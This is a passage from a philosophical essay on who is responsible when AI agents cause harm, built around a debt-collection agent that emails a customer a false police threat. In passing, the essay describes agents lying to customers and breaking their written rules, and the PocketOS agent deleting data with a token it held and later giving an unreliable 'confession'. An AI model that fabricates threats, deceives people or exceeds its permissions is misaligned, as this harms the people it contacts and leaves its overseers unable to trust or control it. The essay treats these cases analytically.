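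By this test, the commander does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, since in a similar situation with slightly better light, it might have detected that they were surrendering. But she does control whether people in the region face a risk of wrongful attack, because they face it if she sends the drone and not if she keeps it on the ground. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to support her responsibility, though it is only part of what makes her responsible. He limits the claim to commanders who really could have kept the drone on the ground.

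The office manager is in much the same position. She couldn't control whether the café owner got a false threat, but she controlled whether ninety customers would get emails nobody had read. Köhler's example of the indeterministic machine supports the same conclusion, since its user controls only whether to switch it on.

If responsibility depends on the choice to run the system, there are three possible verdicts on any resulting harm. The operator was reckless if she knew of a risk that wasn't worth imposing and imposed it anyway. She was negligent if she didn't notice the risk, or didn't take it seriously, but a reasonably careful person would have. Otherwise the harm was an accident, and she is not to blame. (Courts define recklessness and negligence more exactly, and their definitions vary by jurisdiction.) The office manager looks reckless if she had already seen the agent lie to a customer,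 and either negligent or blameless if she hadn't.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, illustrate the difference with two drivers. The drunk driver is indirectly to blame for his crash, as Dan was. The sober driver crashes because the sun is in her eyes, and if she was driving carefully, nobody is to blame. They add that the person to blame may be someone other than the driver, such as a person who sabotaged the car. Similarly, the people who built an AI agent or set it going can be to blame for what it does. They also use this point to respond to the fear that companies could use AI agents to escape blame, arguing that a company that sets up an agent for that purpose is to blame for having done so.

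Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He agrees that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands off target, because she accepted that risk. If autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable, he would say the same about them. But he thinks they differ from shells because they choose their own targets, and he compares them to child soldiers. Sending a child to kill a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, yet the commander doesn't control the child, and the child is too young to be responsible.

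This comparison seems to count against Sparrow. People who send children to kill are among the most blameworthy people in war, and hardly anybody would excuse them because a child picked the victim. Commanders also remain responsible for adult soldiers, who choose their own actions more fully than any drone does. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". The example of grown children doesn't help Sparrow either, because parents stop being responsible for their children partly because the children become responsible for themselves, and a drone never becomes responsible for itself.

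### Whether "accident" is an answer

These replies still leave some harms for which nobody is to blame. Calling them accidents might sound like a new name for the gap.

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He describes an ordinary rover that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the rover falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He treats the learning rover differently, it seems partly because he expects society to depend more and more on such machines, and harms that are nobody's fault would then become normal. Sparrow similarly grants that accidents happen in war, but objects to any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

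Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. But there is never a reason to do what can't be done, so if there is nobody to blame, blame isn't fitting and there is no gap. This conclusion is too quick, because someone who insists that somebody ought to be responsible may mean that nobody should have created a situation in which such a harm has no culprit. Their argument doesn't address that claim, which is close to what Sparrow means.

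Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a better argument about the comparison with human beings. Sparrow's drone seems to leave a responsibility gap because a human who did the same thing would be a war criminal. Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition. He says a gap exists when a minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did it would be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask why an adult human should be the standard. If a small child did the same thing, people would not assume that there must be blame left to assign. Himmelreich notes that animal behaviour would also create gaps under his definition, and he says he hesitates to consider gaps a problem in themselves.

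Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, argue that low risk alone doesn't make a harm an accident. Their example is an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues but is still responsible if she does something wrong. They are right about the employee, but she is a moral agent and the wrong is her own. An operator's wrong, if there is one, is exposing other people to a risk, so the size of the risk matters a great deal.

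Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also criticise the opposite view, that anyone who uses a machine knowing it could go wrong is responsible whenever it does. A man who goes on holiday knows that he might get mugged, but he isn't responsible for the mugging if he takes sensible precautions. The comparison is a little weak because he was risking only himself. But drivers put other people at risk, and knowing that they might hit someone doesn't make every crash their fault.

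So "accident" answers the question of whether anyone is to blame, but it leaves other questions open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, only one of which concerns blame. The others concern whether people can explain what they did, whether officials can account for it to the public, and whether anyone takes on the duty of preventing harm. The café owner may care about an explanation and his money at least as much as about blame. Frequency also matters. One false threat may be bad luck, but a firm can't keep calling it bad luck if its agent sends one every few months.

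### A thousand tasks

Suppose that an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm on each task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of getting through *n* tasks without serious harm is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one serious harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
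| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

The chance passes 50% at 693 tasks. If the office manager's agent emails each of her ninety customers three times, it sends 270 emails, and the chance is about 24%.

An operator who has run 1,000 such tasks can't plausibly say that she could not have foreseen a harm of this kind. She couldn't have known which customer would suffer, or when, but she could have known that one probably would. In Himmelreich's terms, she could control the risk but not the particular harm. How much this weakens her excuse depends on how specific a foreseeable outcome must be, which is the disagreement described earlier. If foreseeing the type of harm is enough, very little of her excuse remains.

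Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics of this sort don't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. A failure rate can't predict the next failure, but people can know that they are imposing a risk without knowing whether harm will follow. The driver with epilepsy can know this about her driving even though she doesn't know whether she will have a seizure on this trip.

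Someone who can foresee a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. A surgeon who performs 1,000 operations, each with a 0.1% risk of death, will probably lose at least one patient. She isn't reckless if the patients needed the operations and agreed to the risk, because if each operation was worth its risk, the whole series was too.

Repetition changes how much precaution is reasonable. Suppose that one email in 1,000 contains a false threat, which costs its victim $5,000. The expected cost of sending one email is $5, and few people would spend an hour to avoid that. Over 1,000 emails the expected cost is $5,000. Spending an hour on a filter that holds back any message mentioning the police or the courts now seems worthwhile, because the operator has to set it up only once. An operator who skips the filter might be blameless if she sends one email but negligent if she sends a thousand.

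Who runs the tasks also matters. If 1,000 people each give the agent one task, the chance that somebody is harmed is still 63%, but each person has imposed only a 0.1% risk. The company that supplies the agent, unlike any single user, could have expected that someone would be harmed.

The calculation's worst weakness is that operators seldom know the rate. The office manager could tell from the dozen courteous emails she had read that the agent was usually polite, but she could learn almost nothing from them about rare threats. If the agent had been making threats in one email out of a hundred, she would still have had an 89% chance of seeing none in twelve. Even at one in five, the chance would have been about 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, she would have had to read about 3,000 emails without finding a threat.

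A user who doesn't know how often her AI agent fails has a better excuse for a failure if she considered how bad one could be and tried to limit the damage, as a careful person would. She might say she had no reason to expect a failure, but she also had no reason to think the rate was negligible, and she chose to let the agent write to strangers.

Tasks are also not independent in practice. An agent with the same model and instructions is likely to make the same mistake with every customer who stalls in the same way. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that it goes wrong on all 1,000 tasks, harming a thousand people, and otherwise it never goes wrong. The average number of harms is still one, and an operator who relies on the low chance of harm overlooks how many people would be harmed.

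Finally, a failure rate covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to count. Suppose the collections agent mentions the café's debt to an AI agent that the café's landlord uses to check on tenants, and the landlord's agent cancels the lease. The office manager may have had no idea that this could happen. She knew that something might go wrong, but something might go wrong with almost anything people do.

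The false police report is different because the harm was familiar, even if the way it came about was new. Human debt collectors have long made empty threats. In a similar example from Matthias, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around a flat, and injures a child. Matthias asks whether this is an unforeseeable development for which nobody is responsible. Anyone who lets a machine run around a flat with a child in it can predict a collision, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the gallop.

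### How much control is enough?

Himmelreich's definition of control is demanding because it requires the outcome to follow the order in every similar situation. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that responsibility requires something weaker, which they call guidance control. Imagine a learner who turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have overruled her and turned right. She could not have made the car go left, but she still steered it right for her own reasons.

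According to Fischer and Ravizza, the learner is responsible because the process that led to her action was responsive to reasons. This requires an ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and an ability to act on them. If she had seen a child in the road, she would have understood that she had to brake, and she could have braked. (They also require that the process be the person's own, which matters for people whom others have manipulated.)

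The office manager's decision to stop reading the emails easily passes this test, because she would have switched the agent off if someone had told her it was lying to customers. But the process that led to the threat also included the agent, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks follow the usual view that such machines can't respond to moral reasons as a person can. So the process was responsive to reasons at the start and perhaps not at the end.

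Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took up this problem in 2018 by applying guidance control to the person and the machine together. They proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates these conditions for AI agents. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would differ if those reasons differed. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to bear responsibility for it.

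The reasons a system might need to track range from those close to a particular action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, to more remote ones, such as her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the first kind and still drive in a way that defeats the second. The collections agent had a similar fault. It responded well to its immediate goal of getting an invoice paid, but not to the office manager's wish to run an honest business. She may well not have understood what the agent could do, so the tracing condition may also have failed.

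If a person had to approve every action, the agent would be back under control but would lose its usefulness. Matthias made this point in 2004 about a program that checks biopsies for lung cancer where there is no pathologist. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval eventually, because a weapon that has to wait for it will lose to one that doesn't.

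Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose, but if she only checked general patterns occasionally, she would miss much of what she cares about. They recommend that she exercise most of her control beforehand, by writing down the rules and values the agent must observe and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she should inspect its records and revise the rules. A human secretary would learn much of this through training and conversation, but she can't count on an AI agent to do so.

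This is sensible advice, but the PocketOS agent broke its written rules. The operator therefore also needs limits, such as the filter on outgoing messages, that work even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

Meaningful human control makes more sense as a standard that people have a duty to meet than as a condition that must hold before anyone is responsible. If it were such a condition, an operator could escape blame by not finding out what her agent can do, because the tracing condition would fail. When the office manager could have learned what the agent might do and didn't bother, the failure of control should count against her.

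### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing talk of responsibility gaps with talk of control gaps, an idea they first set out in 2023. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. A machine has a control gap if it poses a higher risk to others than is morally acceptable for a machine of its type. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human being, because people forgive some flaws as part of being human and need not forgive them in a machine.

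They distinguish the "enablers" of a machine, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators, from people who take a direct part in its decisions. The enablers have a duty to make sure there is no control gap. They can meet it by making the machine respond better to moral reasons or giving people meaningful control over it. They can also lower the risk by putting up barriers around the machine or restricting where and how others may use it. The office manager doesn't fit neatly into either group, since she neither built the agent nor took part in writing the threat. But she decided what it could do without asking her, so she seems to share the duty.

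A control gap can exist without anything going wrong. PocketOS had one as soon as its agent could access a powerful token, whether that was months or minutes before the deletion. On this view, people are directly to blame for leaving such a gap open and indirectly to blame for any harm that results.

The change of vocabulary is useful in practice because people can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. They still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hard part. People who disagreed about whether the office manager was negligent or merely unlucky will also disagree about whether her agent's risk was a control gap or acceptable.

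Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, replaces the idea of a responsibility gap with two others: an epistemic responsibility gap, where it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a control misalignment, where control is not where it should be. The first fits the Therac-25 accidents, where so many people had contributed that it was hard to single anyone out. A case can therefore look like a responsibility gap when someone was at fault but nobody has yet worked out who.

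### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that some gaps can't be closed. They prove a theorem about groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and in which a framework of accountability gives each member a share of the responsibility for every type of outcome. They set out four axioms that such a framework should satisfy:

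- Attributability: a member gets a share only if what it did made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the member did and knew.
- Non-Vacuity: for every type of outcome, at least one member's share is larger than some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares for every type of outcome add up to one.

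The theorem concerns groups that contain a loop, as when a doctor responds to an AI system's advice and the system then takes her decisions into account. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between zero and one. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of hers. *L* is the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop.

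The proof concerns outcomes that arise only from the interaction within the loop. By Attributability, only the loop's members can have a share of responsibility for them. The more autonomous the AI agents are, the less anyone in the loop can predict, and under the model's assumptions no member can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − *L*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *L*, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). When *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is less than one and Completeness fails.

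In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, human traders and AI trading agents form a loop of three, so the limit is about 0.667. If *L* is 0.7, no share can exceed 0.3, the three shares add up to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audits can't fix this unless they also make the agents less autonomous. If people review the AI agents' output and nothing flows back to the agents, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are. All 3,000 groups they simulated behaved as the theorem predicts, but this only checks the model against itself, not against real companies.

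This model can assign shares of responsibility to AI agents as well as people. If machines can't be responsible, the problem is worse than the theorem implies. In a loop with only one human, her share can't exceed 1 − *L*, so some responsibility is left unassigned as soon as the AI agents have any autonomy.

But the axioms cause trouble even without AI. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. Given what the man did and knew, the probability of this was one in six, so the Foreseeability Bound limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else was involved, so the other five sixths belongs to nobody. That can't be right, since he is plainly to blame for the death. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their limit by assuming that the probabilities for everyone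 who contributed add up to at least one, but for rare harms those probabilities often add up to less.

The theorem doesn't apply to an account of responsibility based on risk, because such an account rejects some of the axioms. An operator who was reckless or negligent can be fully to blame for a harm that was unlikely, so the Foreseeability Bound is false. She had to foresee the risk and whether it was worth imposing. When a harm was an accident, nobody is to blame for it, so Non-Vacuity and Completeness are also false, at least if the shares are shares of blame.

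The Foreseeability Bound also depends on how one describes the outcome. If 0.1% of emails contain a false threat, the bound would cap the office manager's share of responsibility for the threat to the café owner at 0.1%. If the outcome is "at least one false threat in 1,000 emails", the cap is 63%. If it is "customers receive emails that nobody has checked", she could foresee it with near certainty, so the bound hardly limits her share.

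Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by appealing to a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has someone to sue. That principle is about liability, so it gives no reason to think that somebody must be to blame. It may well be a good principle, and the café owner might have a claim to his money even if the threat was an accident.

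## Can a person be responsible for harm that was not their fault?

Suppose the office manager had been as careful as anyone could ask. She set up a filter that held back any email containing "police", "court" or "prosecute", and she read a sample of the rest every morning. One Friday evening, the agent told the café owner that "the authorities" had his file and that charges would follow unless he paid by Monday. The filter could hardly have held back every email containing "charges", because half the firm's invoices include delivery charges.

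In this version, the threat was an accident and she is not to blame for it. But if she told the café owner on Monday that it had nothing to do with her and hung up, he would have a second reason to be angry. Several philosophers think she owes him something because she is responsible in a sense that doesn't require fault. Most of them begin with the example of a traffic accident.

### The lorry driver

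Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is sober and alert, and the child darts into the road. Anyone who hears about it will be sorry, but we expect the driver to feel something that a bystander wouldn't. Williams called this agent-regret. It is a painful wish that one's own actions had not led to the harm, often accompanied by a desire to make amends.

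*The Moral of Moral Luck* (Wolf, 2001) changes the case to two drivers, both slightly negligent. Each has put off having his brakes checked, which makes an accident ten percent more likely. A child runs in front of the first driver's lorry and dies, while the second driver gets home safely. The first driver has nightmares and can't drive for weeks. The second reads about the accident in the paper, has his brakes fixed and gets on with his life. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame because they were equally at fault, yet neither reaction seems wrong. We would be appalled if the first driver just fixed his brakes and got on with his life, and we would worry about the second if he had nightmares and couldn't drive for weeks.

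Her explanation is that decent people have a virtue that has no name. They willingly take responsibility for their actions and the effects, and they accept somewhat more responsibility than a bystander could fairly assign to them. For example, someone who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it isn't clear that he was at fault. We expect him to offer, whereas we might admire the same offer from a witness but find it a little puzzling.

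Wolf argues that this is a virtue because it is a kind of generosity and a healthy way to live among other people, whom we constantly affect by accident. Someone who identifies only with what he intended distances himself from everyone else. Her view also helps with the earlier case of the twenty dog handlers, who are equally to blame for each taking a five percent risk, although only one of them has a victim to visit.

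The virtue may extend beyond a person's own actions. Wolf suggests that a parent might offer to pay for a vase her child broke, and the office manager's position is closer to the parent's than to the lorry driver's. But a virtue is a weak basis for a claim. If the café owner is owed an explanation, that can't depend on whether the office manager is generous.

### Making oneself responsible

David Enoch treats taking responsibility as a duty rather than a virtue. His *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) distinguishes between things at the core of a person's agency, things far outside it, and things at its edge. People are responsible for their own actions, which are at the core, whether or not they accept it. Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves is far outside the agency of anyone alive today, so nobody now can become responsible for it, whatever they declare.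 The edge, which Enoch calls the penumbra, includes the acts of one's country and young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own acts.

On Enoch's account, a person isn't responsible for things in the penumbra but can become responsible by an act of will, and sometimes has a moral duty to do so. A lorry driver who shrugs off the accident is then right that he wasn't responsible for it, but wrong not to take responsibility. Enoch thinks this explains agent-regret without implying that luck can make someone more blameworthy. Luck affects only the driver's duties, as it often does. For example, if a stranger collapses in the street, whoever happens to be nearest has duties that other people lack.

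Someone who takes responsibility in this sense mainly takes on duties to apologise, explain and try to put things right. Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, compares this to volunteering to look after a department's coffee machine. Once you have volunteered, your colleagues can complain if you leave old grounds in it.

Mason, in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, suspects that Enoch has really described accepting liability, because a person can accept duties of repair without seeing the event as her own act. That may be true, but it matters less for the office manager than for the lorry driver, because nobody thinks the office manager wrote the threat. The café owner can want an explanation from her without believing that she did.

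### Lapses within one's competence

Joseph Raz argued that people can be responsible, without any act of will, for things they don't adequately control. According to Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me*, Raz holds that a person is responsible for an act if it results from the functioning or malfunctioning of their powers of rational agency.

The word "malfunctioning" covers many everyday lapses. Carrying plates is within a waiter's "domain of secure competence", Raz's term for the range of things a person can count on doing when he sets out to do them. If the waiter drops a plate because his attention wanders for a second, he is responsible, even though he didn't choose the lapse and no earlier decision led to it. He would not be responsible if he dropped it because he fainted. Raz's reason is based on how people see themselves, since a waiter who denied responsibility for every lapse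 could hardly go on thinking of himself as someone who can carry plates.

Critics have found the boundaries of this domain hard to draw. Vargas (2014), in *Razian Responsibility*, calls the notion "suggestive but unclear", partly because Raz doesn't settle whether a person's competence is judged by her own view or an outsider's. Mayr (2024), in *Joseph Raz on responsibility and secure competence*, argues that the account leaves out some things for which people are responsible in Raz's sense.

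Raz's account would apply to an office manager who forgot one morning to switch on the filter. It doesn't clearly apply to the careful manager, because the agent malfunctioned and her rational powers did not. Perhaps a very reliable agent could become part of its operator's competence, as a van is part of an experienced driver's competence, but few people can yet count on an AI agent in that way.

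### Moral entanglement

Goetze's account fits an AI agent more easily because it is about responsibility for what someone or something else does. Goetze first distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming new obligations, and fulfilling existing ones.

Goetze's main example is Alex, whose teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery and injures several people. Alex didn't put her up to it or drive her to it through bad parenting, so he would be wrong to accept fault. But if he feels only what any decent stranger would feel and does nothing for the victims, Enoch would say that he has wrongly failed to take on a duty to apologise and help. Goetze thinks this adds an unnecessary step, because Alex already had those obligations and what bothers us is simply that he didn't apologise or help.

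Enoch argues for keeping the extra step. Suppose the lorry driver ought to visit an injured child in hospital several times. If he never goes, he fails to take responsibility, but if he goes once and never returns, he takes it and then doesn't live up to it. Enoch believes his account is needed to explain this difference. Goetze replies that a driver who goes once has done some of what he owed, while one who never goes has done none, which seems to explain the difference just as well. Goetze's version also fits the café owner better, because he can demand an explanation on Monday morning without first getting the office manager to agree that she owes him one.

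According to Goetze, these obligations come from moral entanglement, the ways a person's identity and agency are connected to what another agent or process does. Entanglement comes in degrees. Alex has obligations to the victims without being to blame, but he would share the blame if he had told Betty to commit the robbery. Goetze allows that people with weaker connections may have to assume obligations in the way Enoch describes, and that those with the weakest connections have no obligations. For example, a citizen who emigrated long ago and has few ties to her old country may owe nothing for its wars.

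Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, applies this to AI developers. Goetze accepts that developers may not be to blame for what a system does, but compares them to the parents of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents should apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, they would be failing to understand part of what being a parent involves.

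Developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. First, a system reflects its developers' choices about which data to train it on, what to reward and when to stop training, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. Second, their professional role puts them in the best position to foresee harm and correct it. When a system harms someone, Goetze thinks its developers should apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened and adjust the system.

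Most of this also applies to operators. Goetze mentions people who use and deploy autonomous systems as well as those who design them, because deployment determines what a system has to respond to. The office manager chose the agent's goal, its access and the people it wrote to, so she is arguably more entangled with this threat than a developer who has never heard of the café. The argument from professional role applies less well to her because she can't retrain the model, although she can switch the agent off and withdraw what it said.

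One problem with basing the office manager's obligations on entanglement is that, according to Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. That is plausible for parents. But an office manager's obligations should depend on her role and not on how much it means to her. One who sees herself mainly as a potter surely owes the café owner no less than one whose job is central to her identity.

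The other problem is that Goetze traces entanglement to uncertainty about where one agent's contribution ends and another's begins. If the firm's records showed exactly what the office manager and the agent each did, the uncertainty would be gone, but the café owner would still be owed an explanation.

### From a gap to an abundance

Maximilian Kiener has given two accounts of why people like the office manager are answerable, and discusses both in his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first, he asked whether people can close responsibility gaps at will. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did. Kiener objected that blame requires fault, so the commander's agreement is unnecessary if she is at fault and can't make blame fitting if she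 isn't.

Answerability is different, he argued, because people can create obligations for themselves. When you promise to help a friend move house, you give him a claim that he can insist on or waive. Similarly, someone involved in developing or using an AI system can make herself answerable for what it did, even after the event. The victim then has a claim to an explanation. An explanation he is owed is worth more to him than one he happens to receive, because it treats him as someone others must answer to. A stranger couldn't make herself answerable in this way. The café owner would be baffled or insulted if someone with no connection to the firm rang him to take responsibility.

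This account had two weaknesses. There was no guarantee that anyone would step forward, although Kiener thought people sometimes had a duty to, and the account seemed to create responsibility out of nothing. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener calls the second the strongest objection to such views and answers it by arguing that there was some responsibility all along.

On his newer account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault, and he developed it in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) to solve a paradox about Williams's driver. The driver is answerable, even though he was careful, because his driving killed the child and all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people.

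Kiener's argument for this builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach but can't do it today, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or making it up to them in some other way. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. Now that a child has died, the next best thing must at least avoid insulting the family, and treating the death as bad luck that didn't concern him would insult them. So he should answer to them, explain how he was driving and acknowledge his part in what happened.

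A critic could object that the driver, unlike the parent, did everything his duty required, so he has no unmet duty that would call for the next best thing. Kiener replies that the driver still failed to achieve the purpose of the precautions. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) offers a more modest explanation. In its example, one person slaps another in the middle of a conversation. The victim may demand an explanation, even if it turns out that a seizure caused the slap, because it was reasonable to suspect that the slap was under control. On this account, the demand is fair because the victim doesn't yet know the facts. Kiener goes further. He thinks the child's parents are entitled to hear from the driver that he was careful, even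 if they already know it. On both accounts, the café owner may demand an explanation on Monday morning, when he has no idea why the firm threatened him.

Kiener applies his condition to AI with an example. Carol designed software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan owns the car and has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault. Kiener holds that both must answer for it, as must any testers, regulators and interface designers whose work contributed. He therefore concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

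The office manager meets the condition because she contributed to the threat by setting up the AI agent, and anyone who collects debts has a duty to guard against false threats, whoever or whatever writes the letters. The condition is harder to apply if the landlord's agent hears about the debt and cancels the café's lease, because whether the manager had a duty to guard against that type of harm depends on how broadly one describes it.

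### Whether repair can replace blame

People who worry about responsibility gaps may feel that this changes the subject, because they asked who is to blame and were told that someone should apologise and explain.

One reply is that blame may matter less than people assume. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) asks what would be so bad about being unable to blame anyone for harm caused by AI. People may want to blame and punish someone after a harm, but that desire doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

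Kiener argues that if people reliably answered for harms, it would be unclear what further need blame would serve. He would still keep blame, since an explanation may reveal that someone was at fault, but he thinks people should ask for the explanation first and blame someone only if it gives them grounds to.

This works for a single accident for which nobody deserved blame. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow's objection that nobody should use systems that regularly cause harm for which no one is to blame. If a firm's agent sends a false threat every month, the firm can't call them all bad luck, and a gracious apology after each one won't be enough. Answering for an accident therefore has to include trying to prevent the next one. Van de Poel and Sand similarly argue that people can take on responsibility for something they don't yet control and then work to gain control of it.

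### Too many people to ask

Kiener recognises that an abundance of responsibility is also a problem. Dozens of people may have contributed to the threat, from the office manager to the engineers who trained the model. The café owner can't demand answers from them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

None of them can escape responsibility by pointing to the others. Kiener borrows Michael Zimmerman's idea that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Someone who contributed less is still answerable for the harm, though her obligation to answer may be weaker.

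In his solution to the dilemma, a person who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they don't treat her unjustly by doing so. She no longer has to create the responsibility, because she already had some. But this still relies on volunteers, and if everyone knows that forty people could step forward, each may wait for somebody else.

Kiener's earlier account offered some guidance on who should go first. It gave more weight to people who were close to the harm in time and place, and to people whose contribution was important. These criteria can conflict, since the office manager was closest to the threat but the developers may have contributed more to it.

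It helps to ask what the victim needs and who can supply it. Unlike the engineers, the office manager can withdraw the threat immediately, but she would need them to find out why the model invented it, and they may not be able to. The café owner needs one person who will deal with him and get the rest from the others, rather than forty apologies. The office manager is the obvious choice because he already has her number. How the costs should be divided is a separate question.

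### People with little power

If the person the victim can reach has to take responsibility for the harm, that person will often be a junior employee. People with more power may be happy to let her take it.

Goetze gives the example of an employee who accepts the blame for a boss's failures because of threats or misplaced loyalty. Goetze also notes that Muslims were pressured to answer for a few extremists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and considers this pressure morally inappropriate. Mason observes that women tend to feel more guilt about their families and homes, while men are under pressure to see themselves as in control of everything. If a mother feels responsible for everything her children do, Mason thinks the right response is usually to persuade her that motherhood doesn't require it.

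This is a serious objection to any view that bases responsibility on identity, because people who have learned to identify with more things would bear more responsibility. Mason answers that a person's sense of who she is can be mistaken, and that a mistaken sense may not support the extra responsibility. The objection has less force against Kiener's condition because that condition depends on what someone contributed and what she had a duty to guard against. A Muslim with no connection to an attack contributed nothing to it, so the condition doesn't make him answerable, however strongly other people associate him with it.

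How much the faultless person has to do also matters. Kiener thinks a short answer can be enough when clearly nobody was at fault. Wolf says other people should comfort the unlucky driver and remind him how little of the accident was his doing. An office manager's colleagues should do the same for her, and her employer shouldn't leave her to deal with the matter alone. A clerk with no say over the agent may only have to give a truthful account and try to get the complaint to someone who can act on it.

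### What the office manager owes

According to Boll, in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, a person who takes responsibility has to respond with appropriate feelings and motives, acknowledge her role and its effect on others, and take steps to repair the damage. The careful office manager would therefore have to correct the error, explain it, apologize and help him get paid.

The correction comes first because the café owner may still think he faces prosecution. She should tell him that the threat was false and that nobody at the firm has contacted the authorities, and confirm this in writing. She should also pause the agent and check whether it sent similar threats to the other customers, who may be just as frightened but haven't called.

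She should explain that an AI agent wrote the email and that she had allowed it to send messages without her approval. She can describe the filter and her morning checks, which will help him see that the firm didn't mean to frighten him. She probably won't know why the agent made the threat. She can ask the supplier, but she shouldn't just pass on the agent's own answer, which may be no more reliable than the "confession" from the agent at PocketOS.

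The apology is harder to word, because it should acknowledge her connection to the threat without confessing to a fault. She could say that she set up the system that wrote to him, that its message was untrue and frightening, and that she is sorry. "I'm sorry this happened to you" would leave out her connection, since a stranger could say it, and "This was all my fault" would be false. On Enoch's account, she may make herself responsible by apologizing this way, while on Goetze's and Kiener's accounts she already owed him the apology.

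The payment should cover what the threat cost him. He owed the invoice anyway, so if it was for $4,000 and the weekend loan cost him $600 in interest and fees, his loss is the $600. The debt belonged to the firm, and the firm got its money early, so the firm should pay. The office manager's part is to put his claim to her employer and press for it. If her employer refuses, she doesn't have to find $600 from her own salary, although Wolf might admire her for offering. (Whether a court would make the firm pay without proof of fault is a legal question.)

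If the agent had already lied to another customer about repossessing his ovens and she had not changed its permissions afterward, she would owe the café owner all of this and he could also blame her. Her apology would be dishonest unless she told him about that earlier lie.

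## Is a person responsible when other people have moved them to act?

Suppose again that the office manager's employer ordered her to hand all collections over to the AI agent. She asked to go on writing the letters herself, but her employer refused, and she needed the job. When the café owner rings on Monday about the false threat, she may well think he is blaming the wrong person, because her employer used her as a tool just as she used the agent.

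Spelled out as an argument, her thought starts from the tool model:

1. When someone uses an instrument and it does harm, the user is responsible and the instrument is not.
2. A person who acts because others have directed her is partly their instrument.
3. So, to that extent, they are responsible for what she does and she is not.

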